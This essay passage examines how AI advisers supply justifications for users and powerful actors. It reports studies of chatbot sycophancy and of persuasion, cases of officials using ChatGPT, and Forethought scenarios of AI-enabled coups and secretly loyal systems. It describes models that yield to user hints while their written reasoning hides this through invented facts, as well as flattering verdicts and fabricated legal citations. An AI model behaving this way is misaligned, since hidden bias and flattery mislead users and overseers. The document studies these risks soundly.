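Some users want the chatbot to make the judgment for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-protecting tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or lead her to hand over a moral judgment or a decision that depended on her values.

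The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe cases of handing over a moral judgment were rarer still. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where the chatbot sometimes declared a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote whole messages that users seem to have sent word for word. A few users later regretted sending them, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred.

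Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

A person who asks an AI for a verdict differs from Elster's speaker, who already knows what he wants and is looking for a way to defend it. But a verdict can also serve as an excuse, as ignorance did for the students who avoided learning how their choice affected a stranger. Someone who says "The AI said she was toxic" shifts some of the responsibility to an adviser that will never have to face her.

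Developers can build a chatbot that argues back. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which, and then choose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the affirming AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Almost half the participants chose the neutral or challenging AI, even though nobody else would see its advice.

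In a longer study, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks. Those with the affirming AI felt surer of their views than those with the challenging one but no surer than those with the neutral one, which is some evidence against the idea that affirmation always inflates confidence. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. Friends and family can object to what someone has done, so a person who consults them less hears fewer objections.

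### Reasoning that hides a bias

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might expose a flattering conclusion as unfounded. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* by asking six models a question, then asking it again with a hint, which was either the user's own opinion or a claim that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model dropped its earlier answer for the suggested one.

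Models usually gave way less often when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen 2.5 gave way to the professor on 84% of the questions it had first answered correctly when it did not write out its reasoning, and on 21% when it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, giving way 25% of the time with reasoning and 16% without. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

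When a model still gave way, its reasoning often hid this. On questions with a correct answer, Feng and colleagues found arithmetic errors, invented facts and contradictions that led to the suggested conclusion. On moral dilemmas and questions of social attitude, they found one-sided arguments that left out the drawbacks. The length, vocabulary and tone of the reasoning hardly changed, so a reader would see little sign that the model had given way. Models also gave way more often on questions without a correct answer, and most justifications of power concern such questions.

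A reader can still question an argument that an AI supplies. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly better option. For each answer, another AI identified the main type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the model the questions a critic would normally ask about that type of argument. Two AI judges then scored the replies on whether the claims were believable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion.

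The models' defenses scored well above the minimum on every measure. Defenses failed most often because their claims, though acceptable and relevant, were not enough to establish the conclusion. The weak replies also contained more hedging. The models defended the reasoning they wrote before a verdict better than the justification they gave after it. For each model, the justification used a different main type of argument from the reasoning in at least 20% of the dilemmas.

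In a person, that mismatch would suggest rationalization. But the measure is rough, because one text can contain several types of argument, and for some models Henselmans and colleagues had only a summary of the reasoning. The two judges were also among the models tested.

The test rewards a model for defending its verdict coherently, whatever the verdict is, so a model could score well for recommending either course in the same dilemma. Henry and Madison could both have done well on such a test. An AI justification that survives questioning is harder for a critic to dismiss, but this alone does not mean that its user asked for less than he wanted.

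### Arguments that persuade other people

To win over an audience, a speaker needs arguments that work on people who do not already agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

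The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

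Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but this closed little of the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write short replies at a human pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its strength seems to have come largely from how much information it could supply.

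A minister who reads out an AI-written speech talks at a human pace, so she may gain much less than these results suggest. Her government would keep the advantage if it let a chatbot talk to each voter separately. But then voters would not know what the others had heard, so they would find it harder to catch the government giving different reasons to different people.

A more persuasive argument should loosen the imperfection constraint and let a speaker ask for more. The persuasion experiments are only indirect evidence that AI would have this effect, because the persuaders did not stand to gain from the policies they defended and so gave listeners no selfish motive to suspect. A landlord who uses the same arguments against rent control may find his tenants harder to persuade.

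### Official reasons written by chatbots

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums, canceled more than 1,400 grants in 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that DOGE adopted the answers wholesale as its reasons for ending the grants. ChatGPT flagged as DEI a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an inclusive experience, a study of how the plastics industry influenced cities, and a book because it explored "a Black-led project".

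Grant recipients and scholarly organizations sued, and in May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. She found that the government had punished disfavored ideas and had singled out grants because they mentioned a particular race or sex. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Sud.ua's *Суд в США признал незаконной отмену грантов после анализа ChatGPT* reports that DOGE had not told ChatGPT what it meant by DEI. McMahon added that it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had guessed at DOGE's motives to please its user.

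Judges who review agencies usually ask whether the stated reason is good enough. Here the stated reasons hurt the government's case more than a weak reason would have, because they were evidence of an unlawful motive. An experienced government lawyer would have looked for a neutral criterion with a similar effect, perhaps the number of people each grant served, which the grant recipients might have found much harder to challenge. The staff's haste helped their critics, as did the written record, which a conversation with a human aide might not have left.

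A written record also exposed a Georgia city manager's use of ChatGPT. In March 2026 the council of Kingsland, a city of 20,000, voted 3–0 to pass an ordinance on data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* relays a report by the news site Transformer, which obtained 1,974 of the manager's chat logs. The manager, Lee Spell, had given ChatGPT another county's draft and told it to rewrite the text for Kingsland. The result referred to a Heavy Industrial zoning district that the city reportedly does not have. Spell told Transformer that every ordinance gets human review.

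The council had skipped the public hearing. In early May, News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported the city's announcement that more steps "could have or should have been taken", which included an apology from the manager. The council soon rescinded the ordinance. The chat logs became public only in December, and Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) takes its title from a message Spell typed to ChatGPT after the vote. ChatGPT could give him a better-sounding account, but that did not save the ordinance, because anyone could check whether there had been a hearing.

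Judges can also adopt reasons they have not checked. In June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed an order in race discrimination suits that former employees had brought against a county school district. The plaintiffs' lawyer drafted the order and the trial judge signed it, although it cited at least one nonexistent case, which the appeals court attributed to generative AI. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the court vacated the ruling on the federal claims and sent it back, though the order also contained other legal errors. The invented case came to light because the school district appealed and the higher court read the citations.

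Officials also use chatbots before they decide. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes chat logs from cities in Washington State. A staff member in Everett uploaded a draft ordinance protecting tenants and asked which policy questions the city should consider. Another, in Bellingham, wanted help persuading the local government to pay for climate action. The Everett request is closer to the early warning that made students in the accountability experiments think more carefully, because the staff member was still looking for problems rather than a defense of the ordinance.

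These cases are a poor guide to how often AI-written reasons fail, because critics found the weaknesses after somebody sued, appealed or got hold of the logs. An official who asks a chatbot for a defensible reason, checks the facts and deletes the conversation leaves an ordinary memo whose authorship nobody has reason to question.

### Private users and people who must answer

Research on sycophancy has studied ordinary users in private. Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed quarrels in their own lives, but none had to defend the chatbot's argument in front of the person they had quarreled with. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations, which seldom reveal what the user did next. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had an audience, but they had nothing to gain from the policy and no later meeting where a listener could quote their words. The DOGE staff and the local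 officials in Georgia and Washington State had both power and an audience, but they are few, and nobody knows what they would have done without a chatbot.

An experiment could combine these conditions by letting some participants divide a sum of money with others and randomly giving them an agreeable AI adviser, a challenging one or none. Half would have to explain their division to the people receiving the rest, who could refuse it and leave everyone with nothing. Researchers would record how much each person claimed, then reverse the roles to see who kept to their principle. If the agreeable adviser made people more confident, they would claim more, and recipients would refuse more often unless the adviser had also made them more convincing.

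## Whether AI-supplied justifications would bind powerful controllers

The recipients in such an experiment could turn down a greedy offer, and the researchers would reverse the roles afterward. A controller, meaning a person or small group with lasting power over a state or advanced AI and little need of others' consent, might never face a refusal or a reversal. Nobody has observed such a controller working with a highly capable AI adviser, so any forecast is an inference from what restrains ordinary speakers, and AI could arguably weaken or strengthen each of those restraints.

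### Principles that fit and do not look it

In Elster's account, a selfish speaker asks for less than he wants because listeners distrust an argument that would give him everything. A capable AI adviser could search for principles that would give him nearly everything and still look impartial, and it could do so on a scale that no human staff could match. Suppose one candidate principle in a thousand qualifies. An aide who thinks of 20 candidates has about a 2% chance of finding one. A group that works through 300, the kind of number Elster had in mind for wage bargaining, has a 26% chance. An AI system that drafts and checks 5,000 has a 99% chance.

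The calculation overstates the adviser's chance of success because it treats the candidates as independent. Many of the 5,000 would restate the same few ideas. Audiences also mostly respect principles they already recognize, such as need, merit or taking turns, but the adviser still needs only one candidate that works.

The effect on demands can be large. The invented speaker from earlier faces an audience that accepts a claim x, between 0 and 1, with probability 1 − sx, where s is the audience's suspicion. Suppose suspicion starts at 1, an AI system working for the speaker can halve it, and an AI system checking claims for the audience can double it.

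| Who has an AI system | Suspicion (s) | Best claim | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Speaker only | 0.5 | 1 (everything) | 0.5 |
| Audience only | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Both, equally good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two systems cancel out in the last row only because the example assumes they are equally good. There is some reason to think the audience's job is easier. Suppose a health minister proposes to divide new hospital money according to each region's population growth since 2017, and her own region comes first. The rule looks neutral, but a critic with an AI system can rerun it for every starting year from 2010 to 2024 and find that her region comes first only with 2017. People could always have done this with a spreadsheet, but few would have spent an afternoon on it.

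The minister's adviser can run the same check beforehand and discard any rule that would fail. The minister then needs a rule under which her region does well whatever the starting year, and such a rule probably reflects something true about the region's needs. If so, two competing advisers would push her toward claims with some merit, which is close to the effect Elster hoped an audience would have.

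That argument depends on publicly available figures. An adviser that can choose among thousands of principles can choose those that are hardest to check, such as ones that rest on a theory of economic growth or on a threat that only the intelligence services can see. The speaker also goes first, so he sets the terms of the debate, and his critics have to find the flaw and then agree that it matters.

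Critics may also lack an independent AI system. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that society is handing a growing share of its decisions to AI systems that have a lot of discretion, and that a handful of companies decide what that discretion is like. If the minister and her critics rely on the same company, and that company relies on the minister's goodwill, the checks may be less strict than the critics realize.

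An adviser could help the speaker without changing how moderate he looks. The formula can mean that each audience refuses any request above some limit. When suspicion is 1, that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker doesn't know the limit, so he asks for half and is refused half the time. If an adviser could predict the limit, the speaker could ask for exactly that much. He would still ask for half on average, but nobody would refuse him, so his expected gain would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. He would also lose the benefit Lerner and Tetlock described, that people think more self-critically when they don't know what their audience wants to hear.

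### Principles chosen with later cases in mind

People often commit themselves by accident. They adopt a broad principle because it wins support at the time, and years later someone they never expected invokes it. An adviser that sees further ahead could prevent this.

In the earlier invented figures, the speaker gains 10 from stating a broad principle but loses 6 if a later case arises and he honors it. A narrow principle gains him 7 with no later loss. If he breaks his word, he loses 8 in reputation. If later cases arise 20% of the time, an unaided speaker should always adopt the broad principle. Over 100 decisions he has to honor it 20 times, and he gives up 120 of a possible 1,000. An adviser that foresaw every later case would recommend the narrow principle in those 20 decisions and the broad one in the other 80. He would then give up only 60, and no one could use his stated principles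 against him in a later case.

But the foresight has to be very good. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time, whether or not a later case is coming. Over 100 decisions it will correctly warn of 16 of the 20 later cases and raise 16 false alarms. A warning is right only half the time, and at even odds the two principles are worth the same, so the speaker might as well ignore his adviser. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would be useful, because its warnings would be right about 69% of the time. If the speaker followed them, he would have to honor a broad principle in only two decisions out of 100.

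Politics is hard to predict over decades. In 1957, an adviser to the governments founding the European Economic Community would have had to foresee that Poland and Hungary would be free to ask for membership in 1989. A clever adviser would therefore probably have the most trouble preventing the kind of constraint that took longest to appear in the historical cases.

A narrow principle drafted to avoid every inconvenient case also invites suspicion, because its exceptions fall in revealing places and an audience with an AI system can list them. This lowers what the speaker can gain from it. If that gain falls from 7 to below 4, the broad principle becomes the better choice even for a speaker who is certain that a later case will come, since 10 − 6 is 4. He would then commit himself knowingly, and the audience's suspicion could restore the commitments that the adviser's foresight had removed.

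When somebody quotes the old principle, the adviser can also draft a distinction in seconds, such as that the rule was about a different kind of emergency or that conditions have changed. If listeners accept the distinction, the speaker loses less than 8 by breaking the rule. If the loss is below 6, the speaker is better off breaking it.

Searchable records have the opposite effect. Suppose listeners impose the penalty of 8 only if they notice the contradiction. The speaker should then keep his word only if the chance of their noticing is above 75%. That chance may often have been far lower when checking meant reading years of speeches. An AI system that compares each new statement with every earlier one could raise it to nearly 100%, at least for public statements.

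Noticing a contradiction is not enough to restrain a powerful actor. Everyone who followed Anthropic noticed when it withdrew its pledge to pause, and the company lost little. Easier checking should therefore help most where contradictions already have consequences, as in court, where a judge can overturn the decision.

The most damaging record may be the log of an official's conversations with the AI adviser. The government lost its case over the humanities grants partly because its staff had typed their question into ChatGPT. A log in which the health minister asks for a rule that puts her region first would hurt her more than any weakness in the rule. This danger applies mainly to officials who use somebody else's system under disclosure laws, since a controller who owns the system can run it without keeping logs.

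Advanced AI might also make some promises almost impossible to break. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant power could entrench a constitution. The power would build an artificial general intelligence whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and give it the means to do so, perhaps by having every military and police robot obey it. The power would also store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

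For Elster's purposes, this would be a consistency constraint that needs no audience. A hypocrite would be unlikely to volunteer for it but might have to accept it to get a deal. It would also preserve a bad principle as faithfully as a good one. Partly for this reason, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorize them, for example after 20 years. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill also gives the example of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

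A renewal date also helps hold a controller to the reasons he gave, because he has to defend the arrangement again to people who can look up his first defense. This works only if he still needs their votes when the date arrives.

### Advice without an audience

The people who carry out a ruler's orders have always been an audience for the ruler's justifications, although they were not chosen for that purpose. Jack Goldsmith worked for the same president as John Yoo but still told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's memo. Soldiers, clerks and lawyers who hear a ruler's reasons can object, delay, leak or resign. An AI adviser supplies reasons but cannot do most of these things, and if it is as agreeable as current chatbots often are, it will rarely object.

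Some writers on AI and concentrated power expect this audience to shrink. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers, according to Forethought's summary. Developers could make AI systems loyal to an individual leader instead of to institutions. The systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could get exclusive access to abilities useful for a coup, such as strategy, cyberwarfare and weapons design.

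MacAskill adds an economic reason in his summary *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*. He claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, "structurally leads to concentration of power" because human labor would soon be worthless. If he is right, people would lose the power to strike as well as the power to resign. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that much past progress against cruelty and discrimination came from mistreated groups protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. The dissidents, tenants and nurses who quoted their superiors' words depended on similar means, or on allies who had them.

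On a more hopeful view, an AI adviser could itself be an audience. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an introduction to an interview, asks whether AI systems should encourage our better nature or simply do as we ask. A system that declined to write a justification containing false claims would slightly hinder the person who wanted it. One that refused to carry out an unlawful order would be a large obstacle and, if the government had no other staff, perhaps a larger one than any human adviser could be.

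MacAskill suggests rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, backed by strict testing and by security that limits even senior executives' access. He would have several companies supply military AI and several branches of government oversee it, with enough transparency for outsiders to spot danger. He would also give citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely distributed. In Elster's terms, the transparency and the advisers would strengthen the audience to which the powerful must justify themselves.

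But controllers choose their advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out instead of whether it is mistaken. A controller who could replace or retrain an AI system would probably do the same. The proposed rules must therefore be in force before he gains that power, and several institutions must be able to enforce them.

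Some controllers may not want a justification. If Kant was right that someone with decidedly superior power does not need to conceal his plans, such a person presumably does not need to justify them publicly either.

Yet rulers who have little to fear from voters still offer respectable reasons for what they do. Most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which, as Forethought points out, "would have looked bizarre even 200 years ago". Rulers may want to think well of themselves or be admired by other rulers, and a controller with advanced AI might want the same. Another explanation is that a dictator needs officers, tax collectors and foreign banks, all of whom find it easier to work for a government that calls itself legitimate. If so, the pretense would end when he could do without them. Both explanations are probably partly right, and because today's dictators still need these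 people, we cannot learn from them how much of the pretense would remain without that need.

The controller might also arrange to hear only agreement. MacAskill thinks people in a future dictatorship would be much more likely to sincerely endorse their leader than to secretly hate him, because the regime would have designed them to do so. He is thinking mainly of AI beings, who he expects to outnumber humans, and also of children whose preferences parents or governments could choose. The leader would not need surveillance, since he would know nobody would rebel. He could make speeches about justice to billions of listeners, and none of them would hold him to what he had said before.

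### Coming to believe the supplied principles

Even if nobody else can hold a controller to his principles, he might follow them because he has come to believe them. The tournament debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted after they spent fifteen minutes preparing an assigned side. A controller who defends one set of principles for years, with an adviser supplying new arguments every day, would probably shift further, although no experiment has lasted that long.

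Whole communities can also come to believe what they first said under pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. But Woodruff faced a much stronger power, and today's members all grew up after the Church had given way. A controller has no stronger power to satisfy and may have no successors. Forethought suggests that digital copies or much longer lives could keep the same people in office indefinitely, and that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs. A leader could then make himself permanently certain of whatever principle he held at the time.

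As with the ward manager who came to believe in her own rule, this would help other people only if the principle were decent. An adviser that looks for the principle most favorable to its user is more likely to supply a bad one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts were more optimistic, and thought that even a global dictator might, in the right conditions, work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. This view has some merit. Many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out, and a truthful adviser could correct both. A leader who believes that only his rule prevents famine may think differently after seeing good evidence to the contrary.

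They nonetheless doubt that the dictator would end up doing what is right. He might let his adviser question everything except a few favorite beliefs. He might not care what is good for others. Or he might find the conclusion too strange to act on. Even an argument that would convince him after a million years of thought might not convince him this week, just as an account of online privacy would not have convinced a Sumerian priest.

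They also consider the possibility that morality has a correct answer that a ruler could learn. On one philosophical view, believing that an act is wrong always makes a person somewhat less willing to do it, so he has a reason not to find out. On the opposing view, he could believe the act is wrong and do it anyway. Many of the students in Jason Dana's experiment chose not to learn what a stranger would be paid, even though finding out was free and only a dollar was at stake. It would not be surprising if a ruler with much more to lose also avoided the truth.

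For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in agreement. People with different values could each get most of what they want if each gives way on matters that the others care about more. This is bargaining in Elster's sense, and MacAskill and Moorhouse share his worry that bargaining can involve threats. Concentrated power undermines this hope as well, because if only a few people have anything to trade with, the best moral views are less likely to be among theirs.

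Timing may matter more than anything else for a controller's motives. A controller who still needs other people has to choose a principle they can accept. If he comes to believe in it before he stops needing them, he might still hold it afterward. This is the most hopeful sequence one can construct from the evidence, and every step is uncertain.

### A controller who still needs officials, voters and allies

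Imagine a president whose government has the world's most advanced AI. After a series of cyberattacks, she wants permanent authority over all the country's large data centers. She can take over the government's own centers by decree, which would give her 40% of what she wants. For the rest, she needs a vote in the legislature and engineers who will follow her instructions. She also needs new chips, which require the cooperation of allies. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry, which would give them substantial bargaining power in the early stages of very rapid AI progress.

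In the numerical example, she should ask for 0.7 of what she wants when suspicion is 1. Her AI adviser looks for an argument that will lower suspicion to 0.5, where she should ask for everything. The adviser proposes the principle that whoever has the best information about an attack should direct the response. The principle sounds sensible, and it would put the government in charge because only the government sees the classified reports.

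Opposition legislators ask their own AI system what else the principle would allow. It answers that hackers have also attacked banks, broadcasters and election offices, so the president could direct those institutions too, and so could any later president whom her own party feared. Some of her supporters begin to hesitate. If suspicion rises to 2, her best claim is 0.45, barely more than she can take by decree.

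Her adviser falls back on a narrower rule that covers only data centers and only the present attacks. Unlike the broad version, this rule raises the question of why the authority should be permanent if the attacks are temporary. The allies ask this too, because they don't want to supply chips for a permanent emergency. The president accepts an 18-month limit, a renewal vote, and a published statement that the authority will last only as long as the attacks do.

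Eighteen months later the attacks have stopped and the opposition has won the legislature. Its members quote the statement. The president's adviser responds that the threat of attack continues even though the attacks have ended. Whether this works depends largely on whether outsiders can count attacks for themselves. If the companies that run the data centers publish the figures, the president will find the authority hard to keep. If only her security agencies have them, the legislators can't check the adviser's claim, just as the parents couldn't see the school enrollment figures.

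AI helps both sides at every stage. The president gets better arguments, and her opponents find the weaknesses in them sooner. She still gets less than she asked for, because the legislators and the allies could say no and had independent means of working out why they should. The result would have been different if either condition had been missing. If the legislators had relied on a system that the president's office supplied, for example, they might have quickly approved the first version.

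Clever opposition can also backfire. With a suspicion of 2, the audience would have refused any claim of half or more, so if she could have seized 60% by decree, she would have had no reason to ask for anything. She would have taken the 60% without making promises or leaving a statement that people could quote later.

### A controller who needs nobody

Suppose the president keeps her authority anyway, and ten years later AI systems collect the taxes, staff the police and the army, and make the chips domestically. She no longer needs the legislators, the engineers or the allies. Her old statement is still in the public record, where anyone can easily find it, and an AI system can list every time she has contradicted it.

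Her critics can do little with the list. She might punish them for compiling it, or amend the law, as Soviet officials did in 1966 when dissidents kept citing it. She might also ignore them, which would be easier than either. Better checking makes people more likely to notice a broken promise, but it does not make them able to do anything about it, and even certain discovery will not deter her if it has no consequences.

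A powerful controller may go on justifying herself out of habit or vanity. Her AI adviser could easily find principles for her, and since nobody can refuse her, it has no reason to look for ones that require concessions. She could announce that a single experienced leader is the best protection against catastrophe, and over the years she might come to believe it completely.

She might keep some of her promises because doing so had become cheap. Forethought expects advanced AI to make whoever decides how society uses its resources millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Feeding, housing and treating every citizen would then cost her very little, and mild embarrassment or a faint wish to be generous could be enough to make her do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution against relying on this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away roughly $50 billion a year, about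 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as a wish for ever more shrines to oneself.

As a controller gets richer, she can more easily keep a promise to feed people, but keeping a promise to hold an election remains just as risky because she could lose. One would therefore expect her to keep the population comfortable and grateful, partly by providing welfare she had once promised to win votes, but to hold no elections. Her subjects would have no protection if she changed her mind about providing for them.

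The remaining possibility is that others turned her words into a stronger constraint while she still needed their agreement. If the legislature in the first scenario asked only for a published reason, she can disregard it now. But if it also insisted that police and military AI come from several companies and obey emergency orders only after a valid renewal vote, she would have had to replace or retrain those systems before she could dispense with the vote. She would probably have offered a good-sounding reason, perhaps that the old systems were insecure, and the legislators would have had to see through it while they could still stop her.
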